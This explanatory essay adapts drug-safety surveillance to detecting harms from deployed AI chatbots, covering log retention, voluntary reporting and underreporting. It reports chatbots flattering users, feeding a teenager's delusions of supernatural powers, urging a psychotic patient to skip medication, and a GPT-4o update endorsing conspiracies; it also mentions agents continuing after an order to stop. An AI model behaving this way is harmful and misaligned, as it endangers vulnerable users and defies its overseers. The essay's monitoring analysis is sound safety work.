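# Detecting harms from deployed AI assistants when interaction data stays private

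## What has to be detected, and what private data rules out

Most conversations with AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are private. Nobody but the user reads them as they happen, and usually nobody else reads them later. Some people come to harm during or after these conversations. Developers, regulators and researchers who want to detect and count those harms, and prevent more of them, can use pharmacovigilance, the surveillance of medicines after they go on sale, as a model. Their own difficulty is that the most direct evidence is often the conversation itself, which outsiders have good reason not to see.

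*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl in London whose parents brought her to an emergency department after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages with a chatbot, going back three months. Its replies falsely assured her that someone she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, they suggested that she had supernatural powers. Her manic symptoms cleared over three weeks of treatment, a depressive episode followed, and her doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder.

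The girl could have recognised the harm, but she later described the chatbot as "like a replacement friend", which suggests she was unlikely to report it. The chatbot's provider could have detected the harm if it kept the messages and ran software that looked for this pattern. Her parents found out only once they had the phone, and they told the doctors. A regulator had no information about the case until Aquilina published it in June 2026, and even the published abstract does not name the chatbot.

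It is also unclear how much the chatbot contributed. The girl probably had a viral infection, she was drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks, and she had a history of anxiety and depressive symptoms and a family history of mood disorder. There may not have been a single alarming message to detect. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a clinical article from 2026, describes a minority of chatbot users who drift towards delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point. They can start losing sleep and withdrawing from other people while each reply looks harmless.

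### Basic terms and four tasks

In drug safety, what happened to the girl is called an adverse event, meaning a harmful occurrence after use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. *Understanding current practice, identifying barriers and exploring priorities for adverse event analysis* quotes the standard medical definition, which covers any "untoward medical occurrence" during treatment and requires no causal link. The term is deliberately broad so that people can record events before determining their causes. A signal is evidence that a product may cause a certain harm, strong enough to justify investigation but not to prove causation.

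Statistical analysis of cases also requires a denominator and a background rate. The denominator is the number of people or conversations exposed, which is needed to convert a count of harms into a rate. The background rate is how often the same harm occurs in comparable people who did not use the product.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20 in every 100,000 young people have a first psychotic episode each year, regardless of chatbot use, and that a product has five million young users. About 1,000 of those users will then have a first episode this year even if the product causes none. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends calculating how probable the observed number of cases would be from the background rate alone, then repeating the calculation with the cases multiplied by up to ten to allow for underreporting. If the true multiplier is ten,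 50 reports represent 500 cases, half the expected number, while 200 reports represent 2,000, twice the expected number. An analyst who doesn't know the underreporting rate, the share of adverse events that never reach the reporting system, cannot tell whether the product's users are having more first episodes than expected.

People tend to speak of "detecting harms" as one job. It is at least four, and they need different evidence.

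Noticing a new kind of harm requires the least evidence. One well-described case can be enough if somebody connects the illness with the chatbot. In a clinical vignette from *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026), nobody made that connection at first. A 19-year-old man with psychosis was not improving on his medication, and the drug appeared not to work. Then a peer-support worker who had won his trust learned that a chatbot was encouraging him to skip doses.

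Estimating the rate of a harm takes a reasonably complete count and a denominator. A striking case history supplies neither.

Attributing the harm to a product requires a comparison that is easy to get wrong. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, explain confounding by indication with the example of antidepressants. Severely depressed people are more likely to receive the drugs and more likely to be suicidal, so the drugs can appear to cause suicidality that the depression caused. Similarly, people may turn to chatbots because they are already lonely or distressed. Attribution also requires knowing which product and version the person used.

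Acting on a harm takes somebody with power over the product and a view about how much evidence is enough. The other tasks do not always have to be finished first. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of the new version flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that the company had missed the problem beforehand and learned of it from the complaints. Attribution was easy because the complaints followed a sudden change, and nobody needed a precise rate to justify withdrawing the update. Dai and colleagues doubt that other harms will be as easy to notice, because the flattery affected nearly everyone and produced funny screenshots,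 whereas many serious flaws affect a small group of users and would never go viral.

### Why testing before release misses rare harms

Developers test their models before release, but judging by the arithmetic, even extensive testing is unlikely to make monitoring after release unnecessary.

Suppose a harm occurs with probability *p* in each of *n* independent test conversations. The chance of seeing no harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If none is seen, the 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which that chance is 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact solution, which at this confidence level is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit for large *n* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

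A developer who runs 100,000 test conversations and finds no instance of a harm can be 95% confident that it occurs in no more than about 1 conversation in 33,000. At a billion conversations a day, that limit still allows about 30,000 harms daily, though the true number may be far lower, or zero. A billion is a round figure, but the order of magnitude is realistic. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had close to a billion weekly users in mid-2026, and *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, from the marketing firm Superlines, gives OpenAI's latest official count as more than 2.5 billion messages a day. To lower the limit to one harm a day, the developer would need three billion test conversations with no harm found, which is three days of worldwide traffic at the assumed rate.

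Testing can rule out even less than this, because the formula assumes that test conversations resemble real ones and that the tester recognises the harm on sight. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which describes Anthropic's system for summarising how people use Claude, observes that tests before release can only look for problems somebody has thought of. For a harm like the London girl's, the tester also has to count people followed over three months rather than single conversations. A developer who simulated 1,000 such users for three months each and found no harm could rule out only rates above 1 in 333, which would still allow three million cases among a billion users.

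*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) calls harms that build up over months "undetectable in principle" by fixed checks on content before release. That seems right for fixed checks on single answers. Simulating long relationships between users and assistants could reveal some of these harms, but the simulation would need to imitate vulnerable users convincingly, such as a lonely 13-year-old.

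Medicine regulators face the same arithmetic with much smaller numbers. In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) examined the 498 new medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. Excluding drugs for rare diseases, companies had given the median medicine to 1,787 people before approval, so they could easily have missed a side effect that affects fewer than about 1 in 600. For rare-disease drugs, the median was 333 people. Regulators therefore treat what they know at approval as provisional. They collect reports from doctors and patients, search them for patterns and require further studies; 82% of the 498 medicines already had extra safety monitoring planned when they were approved. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a 2026 systematic review, found that about a third of the new therapies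 approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed significant safety action, most commonly a new label warning of the most serious kind. However, a medicine stays the same substance over time, while a developer can change the model behind a chatbot overnight and keep the name, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

### Four privacy arrangements

How much evidence remains after a harmful conversation depends on where the model runs and who keeps the text. There are four main arrangements, and a single company may offer more than one.

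With ordinary consumer accounts, the provider typically stores the logs and restricts which of its staff may read them. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* states that chats stay on the account until the user deletes them. OpenAI then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already separated them from the user's identity or must keep them for security or legal reasons. It may keep "temporary" chats for up to 30 days for safety. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same 30-day period after a user deletes a conversation. If automated systems flag a conversation as breaking Anthropic's usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven.

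Nearly every kind of detection remains possible here, at least for a while. Software can read months of one person's conversations in order, count how often a pattern occurs, compare model versions and check old logs for answers to questions nobody had thought of at the time. The missing data is what users delete. In Palaniyappan and Krishnadas's vignette, the treatment plan included deleting the chat history, which was sensible care but also destroyed the record. A flag would preserve such a text for longer, but a flag requires a breach of the usage policy, and a person becoming delusional may not have breached it.

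Under zero data retention, the provider deletes prompts and answers once they are processed. Providers offer this arrangement to businesses that build on their models, which may in turn serve the public. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the existing safety checks under this arrangement evaluate each interaction on its own. A request to a model usually includes the earlier turns of the same chat, so an automated check can cover one long conversation, but it cannot connect a user's separate conversations. Afterwards the provider has the result of the check but no text to verify it against. Researchers lose these users too. Tamkin and colleagues, for example, excluded zero-retention customers from their analysis.

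From June 9, 2026, Anthropic required businesses to accept 30 days' retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies this by saying that some attacks "only become visible across multiple requests", and promises that by default no employee can read the stored text. The company expected the policy to be unpopular, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. In August OpenAI instead previewed a system that looks for patterns across interactions while the text stays in storage the customer controls, or under encryption keys the customer holds. OpenAI receives only a narrow signal about the type and severity of the problem. Two weeks later Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a comparable design, with zero retention for eligible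 customers in the meantime. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that by late November business customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

With these designs, the customer may still have the text even if the provider retains none. But the two companies built them to detect misuse: repeated attempts to defeat safeguards, espionage, extortion, and software agents that continue after an order to stop. A user who is becoming unwell produces a different pattern, and a narrow signal will include it only if someone has created a category for it.

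A provider can also run the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area of a computer whose operator cannot read the data inside. The conversation takes place in the provider's data centre, but the provider sees only what the software in the TEE releases, which could include a daily count of conversations that match some description. The provider cannot re-examine last month's conversations or read a doubtful case to check whether the software judged it correctly. It can therefore still estimate the rate of a known harm, but will find it much harder to notice an unforeseen one.

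Finally, the model can run on the user's own device. A phone maker that supplies the model can still program the phone to send back counts. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the developer may receive no data at all. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that more companies are turning to open models because they want guaranteed control of their data. The developer of such a model cannot see cases of harm and does not know how many people use it, so it cannot calculate a rate of harm. It also cannot withdraw copies already downloaded. The remaining sources of evidence are the history on the device, if the software saves one, and the people around the user. The London parents found their evidence on a phone, and could have done so whatever data the provider kept.

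### The case for and against central logs

It would be easy to conclude that providers should simply keep everything. The people in the logs have strong reasons to object.

Users tell assistants things they tell few others. Aquilina cites a survey of almost 11,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in which a quarter reported using chatbots for mental health support. Any store of such conversations can leak, and removing names is weak protection when the text itself describes the person's life. Courts can also gain access to it. During the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, a court order forced the company to preserve chats that users believed they had deleted. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports more than a million views for one user's complaint that a judge might now investigate deleted chats. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for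 a legal privilege for conversations with AI, like the one that protects conversations with a doctor or lawyer.

People who expect their conversations to be read may also stop confiding in an assistant. The closest evidence concerns companies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* relays a report that firms are limiting their use of advanced models to protect their intellectual property. An individual, such as a frightened teenager, may react more strongly than a company or not at all. If users do hold back, central logging weakens the evidence it is meant to collect, and some users lose a source of help.

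Only stored text, however, can provide the order of events over months, an exact denominator for calculating rates, and the model version behind each reply, and let investigators ask new questions of old data. Without it, they must decide in advance which harms to count, even though the most important harms may be ones nobody predicted.

Even full logs would miss many harms. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were operational faults, which monitoring should be best at catching. Harm to a person is harder to detect because much of it happens outside the conversation. The London girl's hospital admission and diagnosis were not in her messages, though signs of sleeplessness and grand ideas may have been. The paper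 concludes that detecting some diffuse harms depends entirely on reports from the people affected.

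## Voluntary reports from users, families and clinicians

The person affected, or someone close to them, can report a harm no matter who keeps the logs. For more than sixty years, medicine has collected unsolicited, voluntary reports of suspected adverse events, known as spontaneous reports.

### From thalidomide to the Yellow Card

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and pregnant women in dozens of countries took it for nausea. It harmed at least 10,000 children, many of whom had shortened or missing limbs. In December 1961 William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, wrote to *The Lancet* that he had seen severe malformations in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug, compared with about 1.5% of babies in general. He asked whether colleagues had seen the same. McBride could identify a product, a specific harm and a background rate, but no office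 was collecting the cases that other doctors had presumably noticed one at a time.

In 1964 Britain's new drug safety committee asked every doctor and dentist to report suspected reactions on reply-paid yellow cards. The country's medicines regulator still runs the Yellow Card scheme, now mostly online. Since 2005 patients and carers have also been able to report, and anyone reporting need only suspect that a medicine caused the reaction.

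A 1962 US law required drug companies to report adverse reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025). Those reports, and voluntary ones from doctors and patients, go into a database long known as FAERS. Vaccines have their own system, VAERS, which the FDA runs jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to KFF's *How Does the Federal Government Monitor Vaccine Safety?*, VAERS replaced a smaller CDC system in 1990, after lawsuits against vaccine makers led Congress to require safety reporting. In March 2026 the FDA began moving its databases, which had been receiving about 6 million reports a year, to a single platform. The new platform replaces FAERS, displays VAERS data, and publishes reports as they arrive instead of every quarter.

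### One report, from form to reviewer

Suppose a woman phones a drug company because her 71-year-old father turned yellow three weeks after starting its new pill. *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance* (Ball and Dal Pan, 2022), written by two FDA officials, describes what happens next.

The company first checks for the four elements of a valid case report: an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspect product and an adverse reaction. The daughter's call has all four. "Identifiable" need not mean named, and an age and sex can be enough to show that a real patient exists. A rumour that "people are getting ill on this drug" would not count as a valid report.

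Next the company decides whether the event is serious and whether the drug's label already mentions it. Under US rules, an event is serious if it involves death, a threat to life, a hospital stay or permanent disability, so the father's case qualifies if the hospital admits him. The company also asks the daughter for missing facts, such as his other medicines and how much he drinks. It then sends the FDA a file in an international standard format, with coded fields and a free-text account of the case. The codes come from a shared medical dictionary, so "turned yellow" and "jaundice" are recorded under the same term.

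At the FDA, someone has to notice if the hospital also reported the same man. A reviewer then considers the timing, other possible causes and whether the symptoms fit the definition of the suspected illness, usually alongside similar cases. Ball and Dal Pan acknowledge that this judgement still depends mainly on experts weighing all the evidence together, and that nobody has described how they do this precisely enough to automate it.

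Most American drug reports come through manufacturers, which submit nearly two million a year, while the public sends several hundred thousand directly. Manufacturers have a legal duty to forward the reports they receive, but AI providers' duties are much narrower.

Anyone can report to VAERS, for themselves or for someone else, and the system accepts every report without judging the cause. For serious reports that do not come from a manufacturer, staff routinely request the medical records, according to *Adverse events after vaccination among HIV-positive persons, 1990–2016*. Outsiders do not see what staff learn from them, because the public database holds only the initial report (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

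A few good reports can be enough to act on. In July 1999 the CDC published 15 cases of bowel obstruction in infants who had received RotaShield, the first licensed rotavirus vaccine, all of them reported to VAERS. CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, an opinion article by the physician Jake Scott, recounts that the CDC advised postponing further doses while it investigated. Studies comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated infants then confirmed that the vaccine raised the risk of obstruction, and it left the market.

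### How far the drug analogy holds

RotaShield had been on sale for less than a year when those 15 cases appeared, which was quick for a vaccine. An assistant's provider might replace the underlying model more than once in that time, so reports about the first version could arrive after it had been replaced. The delay matters less if the harmful behaviour carries over from one version to the next, as a tendency to flatter users might. Analysts would need to group reports by product as well as by version, because grouping by version alone could split one real pattern into several that each look like chance.

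A medicine comes in a labelled box, but people who report harm from an AI assistant may not know which model they used. An assistant may send a question to one of several models without telling the user which, and features such as memory of past chats make the product somewhat different for each person. Many people also use a model through another company's app and never learn who made it.

The biggest disadvantage compared with drug reporting is probably that chatbots usually have no prescriber. A doctor who prescribes a drug knows when the patient started it, can recognise a side effect and has been told where to report. The professional who sees harm from a chatbot may be an emergency doctor or a school counsellor who has no reason to ask about chatbots. In the London case, the doctors learned of the messages from the parents. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) discuss adapting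 drug safety methods to AI in healthcare, which is an easier case than consumer assistants because a hospital often chooses the product and trained staff use it.

Voluntary reporting has two advantages for AI assistants over drugs and vaccines, though. CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* explains that rates are usually impossible to calculate because nobody knows how many people received the vaccine. An AI provider that runs its own service knows how many conversations each version handled, so rates can be calculated if the provider shares that number. Assistants can also have a report button inside the product.

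### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that they knew of no public reporting system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Their proposal, aggregated individual reporting, has three parts. The evaluated system is the product that people report on, such as ChatGPT or a bank's loan algorithm. The affected population is everyone entitled to report, which can include users' friends and relatives. The administrator is the organisation that collects and interprets the reports.

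In this design, people report specific experiences, the administrator combines the reports over time to describe how the AI system behaves, and certain findings lead to action. One of the paper's examples is a hospital that collects clinicians' complaints about an AI tool for writing up appointments. If the complaints showed that the tool tends to make mistakes with medicines taken on a schedule, the hospital could warn its staff and tell the developer.

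The strengths and weaknesses of a reporting system depend on who administers it. A first-party administrator, such as OpenAI collecting reports about ChatGPT, knows when it changed the model, can gather more data and can withdraw a bad version. It can also define the problem narrowly, ignore the findings or keep them secret. A second-party administrator is an organisation that uses the product, like the hospital above. It cannot alter the model, but it controls how its own staff use it and has some influence as a customer. A third-party administrator, such as a regulator or charity, is independent but sees little beyond the reports and has to rely on legal or public pressure. Charities also run out of money, and Dai and colleagues mention outside auditing projects that have disappeared.

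When a lonely teenager uses a chatbot at home, no one else is there to notice and report harm. For consumer assistants, the best arrangement is probably to have a third party collect the reports and to require the provider to answer its questions about versions and numbers of users.

The same paper contrasts VAERS with the complaint database of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency. The bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, and the bank has to respond. The customer may get a refund, but the process does not involve checking whether thousands of others have the same problem. VAERS staff look for harms that are reported unusually often after a particular vaccine. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that came from the bureau's complaints. The bureau has long said that complaints help it decide which firms to examine, so the contrast may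 be less sharp than Dai and colleagues suggest. Their better evidence is that academics have found worrying trends in the bureau's data, so the data could support a search for patterns.

Even a search for patterns can miss a harm that falls on one group. Doctors noticed cases of heart inflammation early in the rollout of the COVID-19 vaccines, but only later analysis of VAERS reports showed that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that splitting the reports by age and sex from the start would have shown this sooner. Reports about AI would also need to be split by group, for instance if a companion persona were harmless to most adults but dangerous to people prone to mania.

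A reporting system for AI assistants would also have to resolve individual cases. A father who reports that his son is talking to a chatbot about suicide wants someone to intervene that night, and a finding six months later would come too late to help him.

Another 2025 proposal, from Longpre and colleagues, borrows from software security, where outside researchers find a flaw, report it on a standard form and expect legal protection for having looked. This works for faults that a skilled person can demonstrate on demand, but it suits the London case badly because her parents could not have reproduced a three-month relationship. Dai and colleagues, in a separate 2025 proposal, add that flaw disclosure usually ends when the developer fixes the reported fault, without combining reports to see what they have in common.

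Gailmard and colleagues surveyed 11 American reporting systems, covering areas from medicines to near misses between aircraft. They recommend requiring developers to report a short list of severe events and letting everyone else report a wider range voluntarily. They warn that a broad mandatory list would overwhelm the agency with trivial reports. But a short list would include a slowly developing delusion only once it had led to hospitalization or worse, so early warnings would have to come from voluntary reports.

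They also want legal protection for those who report, modelled on aviation, where pilots who report a mistake can avoid losing their licence. With assistants, this would mostly help companies and their employees, since a parent, for example, has no licence to lose. Users worry instead that the transcript that proves the harm may also record their drug use or an affair.

### A report form for an AI assistant

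The form below applies these ideas, with sample entries loosely based on the London case. "Not known" marks details a parent probably would not know.

| Field | Sample entry | What it allows | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Parent; happy to be contacted | Follow-up questions; removal of duplicates | A family tie and a contact address |
| Person harmed | Girl, 13, UK | Comparison with the background rate at that age | That the user is a child |
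| Product and model version | App name; version not known; dates of first and last use | Attribution to a version; a check for a rise after an update | Little by itself |
| Features in use | Text chat; memory not known | A search for harms that cluster around one feature | Possibly intimate habits, such as a romantic persona |
| Duration | Three months, thousands of messages | Telling a gradual harm from one bad answer | Daily routine, including nights awake |
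| Harm | A week without sleep, delusions, hospital admission | A judgement of seriousness; grouping of similar cases | A diagnosis; with a date and town, perhaps her identity |
| Prior vulnerability and other causes | Anxiety; mood disorder in the family; viral infection; energy drinks | A judgement of what else could explain the illness | Her medical history and that of relatives |
| Transcript excerpt (optional) | Replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers | A check on what the assistant wrote | Anything in the text, including other people's secrets |

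Few people can name the model version, and some will guess. Dates are more reliable, and a provider can use them to look up which version was answering. A form designed around single bad answers can easily omit the question about duration. Asking it allows for reports like the example from Dai and colleagues, in which someone writes that for two weeks the model has been "telling my partner that they are a 'chosen one'".

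Prior vulnerability is the most awkward field to include. Reviewers need it to separate the chatbot's contribution from an illness that was already developing. But the question will put some people off, and in a lawsuit a provider could use the answer to argue that the user was ill anyway. The field should be optional, and a third-party administrator could withhold the answer from the provider unless the family agreed to share it.

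The transcript is the most revealing part of a report, so the user should choose the passages, black out names and see exactly what the form will send. But people tend to pick the most shocking reply, while the harm may lie in hundreds of mild ones. A few messages each from the beginning, middle and end would show more of how the conversation changed. A provider may delete a temporary chat within 30 days, so the form could offer to have the conversation preserved, unread, while the user decides what to send.

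If the user is a child, is too ill to decide whether to release their chats, or has died, someone else has to decide. A relative can describe what they saw without releasing any chats, and the form should accept such a report as complete, because requiring a transcript at the start would exclude many of the worst cases. An adult who recovers could add an excerpt later.

### Where people can report now

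ChatGPT and Claude have a thumbs-down button under each answer, which sends the provider the user's comment along with the conversation. The button works well when an alert user objects to a particular reply. But a person in the middle of a delusion is likely to press thumbs-up instead, and a parent or doctor without access to the account can't use the button. Relatives can write to customer support, but the company may be unable to find the right account or discuss it with them. Even users who complain themselves may not get a useful response at first. This happened to Allan Brooks, a Canadian man who told OpenAI about his weeks of delusion with ChatGPT.

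Public bodies each accept only some kinds of report. The Yellow Card scheme and the FDA accept reports about medical devices, including software, but a general assistant counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The FDA also plans to handle consumer complaints and whistleblower submissions on its new platform, but only for products it regulates. The US Federal Trade Commission takes complaints about almost any business, and a user's relative can file one. Under the EU's AI Act, anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the Act can complain to a national authority, though a person can come to harm without any breach.

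The AI Incident Database, which is run outside government, accepts cases from anyone. Its founder began it in 2018 because AI companies were repeating one another's mistakes. Its entries are mostly news events, so it is not designed to collect many small complaints about one product. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary national hub for AI incidents, probably at the US standards institute NIST, where whistleblowers could also report.

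A family that used all of these channels would describe the same events on several forms, and no one would be responsible for linking the reports.

### False, coordinated and strategic reports

Jim Laidler, an anaesthetist, once sent VAERS a report claiming that he had become the Incredible Hulk after a vaccination. According to the encyclopedia article *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System*, the report went into the database. A staff member then contacted Laidler, who agreed to have it deleted. The story also shows that following up on reports can remove a false one, at least when the report is absurd and the sender answers honestly, although people usually tell it to criticise VAERS.

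VAERS's *Report an Adverse Event* warns that knowingly filing a false report is a federal crime. That may deter a doctor who gives a real name, but it will do less to deter anonymous users who are angry that a company has retired their favourite model and might file hundreds of complaints about its replacement. A competitor or someone suing the provider could also have reasons to exaggerate. Language models have made it easy to write a thousand plausible, differently worded reports.

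Some misleading reports will contain real transcripts. Dai and colleagues note that when users complained about the flattering version of GPT-4o, some posted answers they had deliberately provoked with odd prompts. Those answers were poor evidence of what happened to ordinary users.

It is safer to accept every report, as VAERS does, and treat each as unverified than to reject those that seem implausible. A filter strict enough to reject a report that a vaccine had turned someone into the Hulk might also have rejected a report that a chatbot had persuaded a girl she had supernatural powers.

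Checking a random sample of reports gives an estimate of how many are false. Suppose an administrator has 2,000 reports of one harm, investigates 100 of them at random and finds that 30 are false. About 600 of the 2,000 are then likely to be false and, allowing for chance in the sample, roughly 1,200 to 1,600 are genuine. The estimate is less reliable if many reporters cannot be reached, which is a reason to ask for contact details even if they are optional.

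Providers could attach a digital signature to each conversation, so that an outsider could confirm that the text came from the product and that nobody had edited it. The user would hold the signed copy, so this could work even if the provider keeps no text. The signature would not show whether the user had provoked the answer, and this approach would not work for a model running on the user's own computer.

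Reviewers should look more closely at sudden bursts of similar reports but should not dismiss them for that reason alone. A burst can come from an organized campaign, but it can also follow a real problem, as it did after the GPT-4o update in April 2025.

Rewards can also distort reporting. In October 2026 the US health department announced that it would reimburse doctors who report suspected vaccine injuries (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). Scott objects that this would increase the number of recorded injuries whether or not actual injuries rose. His objection is reasonable, but doctors need time to fill in the forms, and unpaid reporting is biased towards people who are angry or have time to spare. Dai and colleagues list the option of paying only for reports that turn out to identify a real problem. That gives people less reason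 to invent cases, but it favours faults that are easy to prove.

Published reports can also be misused. Anti-vaccine groups have circulated raw VAERS reports as if each were a confirmed injury. The FDA's new platform publishes reports in real time, and CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* found it unclear how anyone would check their credibility first. Keeping reports secret would prevent this misuse, but it would also let a provider or regulator withhold evidence of a real pattern. An AI reporting system could publish totals promptly, say how many reports it had checked, and give the number of users for comparison. Full narratives need more care, since a few details about a 13-year-old's breakdown may be enough for her classmates to recognise her.

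## How many harms go unreported

Even without false reports, a reporting system would count only the harms that somebody chose to report. For medicines, researchers have measured how many harms go unreported. The most commonly quoted figure comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), which draws on 37 studies from 12 countries.

Each study compared the voluntary reports with a fuller count of reactions. Researchers got that count through intensive data collection, such as checking every hospital admission for reactions or, in general practice, asking the doctor of every patient who received a drug what happened next. They then looked up how many of those reactions had reached the reporting system. At one British hospital, there were 1,420 suspected reactions over three years. Official guidelines called for doctors to report 477 of them on a yellow card,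 and researchers could confirm that doctors had sent 30 cards, about 6%.

Across the 37 studies, the median underreporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. This is a wide range, because each report represents five or six reactions at 82% and 50 at 98%.

The evidence is mixed on whether doctors are more likely to report serious reactions. Five general-practice studies gave a median underreporting rate of 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, but in five hospital studies the median for serious reactions was still 95%. Nineteen studies that each followed a particular drug and a particular serious reaction had a median of 85%, so in the median study doctors reported roughly one case in seven.

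Later work has mostly shown how much the reporting rate varies. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a 2022 review, cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Only 4% of 674 episodes reached the national reporting programme. Staff at one Australian centre reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions.

*Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug-induced' disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared yellow cards with English hospital records for 20 types of reaction. The number of yellow cards ranged from 0% to 130% of the number of hospital cases. A figure above 100% means the hospital records were missing cases too. Intensive searches probably also miss some reactions, so the true underreporting rate is probably higher than the measured one. But many unreported reactions are mild and familiar, and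 regulators lose little by not hearing of them.

### Why people do not report

In 1976 William Inman, a British drug safety specialist, proposed a list of reasons why doctors fail to report adverse drug reactions. It became known as the "seven deadly sins", although later versions have more than seven. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) checked an expanded list against 65 studies, most of them surveys.

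| Reason | What it means | Studies that found it | Average share of respondents citing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Not knowing what to report, or how | 86% | 38% |
| Lethargy | No time or interest; putting it off | 85% | 33% |
| Complacency | Believing that drugs on sale are safe | 46% | 29% |
| Diffidence | Fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% |
| Insecurity | Believing that nobody can tell what caused the reaction | 34% | 34% |
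| Legal fears | Fear of becoming involved in a lawsuit | 29% | 20% |
| Indifference | Believing that one case adds nothing | 28% | 24% |
| Payment | Wanting a reward for the work | 22% | 22% |

The reasons people give for not reporting may not be the ones that stop them. *Predictive Factors of Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions among Community Pharmacists* is a better test because it compared 277 Korean pharmacists who reported reactions with 621 who did not. The two groups did not differ clearly on lack of time or lack of pay. The non-reporters were much more likely to say that they didn't know how to report, found the procedure complicated or worried about liability. If that holds elsewhere, a short form that is easy to find should increase reporting more than paying people to report.

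Patients are a closer match for users of AI assistants, but they have been studied much less. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) found only 13 studies. Ignorance was again the most common reason for not reporting, appearing in ten of them. Other patients thought reporting was the doctor's job, or saw no point once the reaction had passed. In all three studies that found a difference by education, better-educated patients were more likely to report. A count of reports may therefore understate harm to people with less schooling.

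Attempts to raise reporting work for a while. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* cites studies in which payment, training or both led hospital clinicians to report more. At a hospital in Tehran, the number of staff who had ever reported a reaction rose from 7 to 18 out of 82 after clinical pharmacists began a programme to encourage reporting, but more than three-quarters had still never reported one. García-Abeijon and colleagues report that the effect of training sessions fades, and that the reasons for not reporting had barely changed since their group's 2009 review.

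### Why a count cannot simply be multiplied

If people report 6% of harms, 60 reports imply 60 / 0.06 = 1,000 harms. This estimate is accurate only if the 6% reporting rate holds for the product, type of harm and period in question.

Suppose users report 6% of the harms from assistant A and only 2% of those from assistant B. If A has 60 reports and B has 40, the true totals are 1,000 harms for A and 2,000 for B. Applying the 6% rate to both would put B's total at 667, a third of the real number, and would wrongly rank A as the more harmful product. Underreporting can cancel out in some ratios, but not in a comparison of raw counts like this one.

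The reporting rate also changes over time. Ghana's reports rose from 13 to 126 per million people between 2012 and 2018, according to *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023). Medicines there are unlikely to have become ten times as dangerous in six years. Publicity can raise the reporting rate much faster. *GLP-1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events*, a review of the diabetes and weight-loss drugs, warns that media attention may influence which reactions people report. If a news story raised the reporting rate for an assistant from 2% to 6%, reports would triple even if the number of harms stayed the same.

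Reporting also depends on a product's age. British regulators mark new medicines with a black triangle and ask doctors to report every suspected reaction to them, however minor. At the British hospital with the 477 cases, most of the unreported reactions were well-known reactions to established drugs. For some drugs, but not all, reports peak early and then decline, a pattern called the Weber effect. Interest in an AI assistant probably peaks at each launch, when users compare the new version with the old one. A delusion that takes three months to develop would come to light after that interest had faded.

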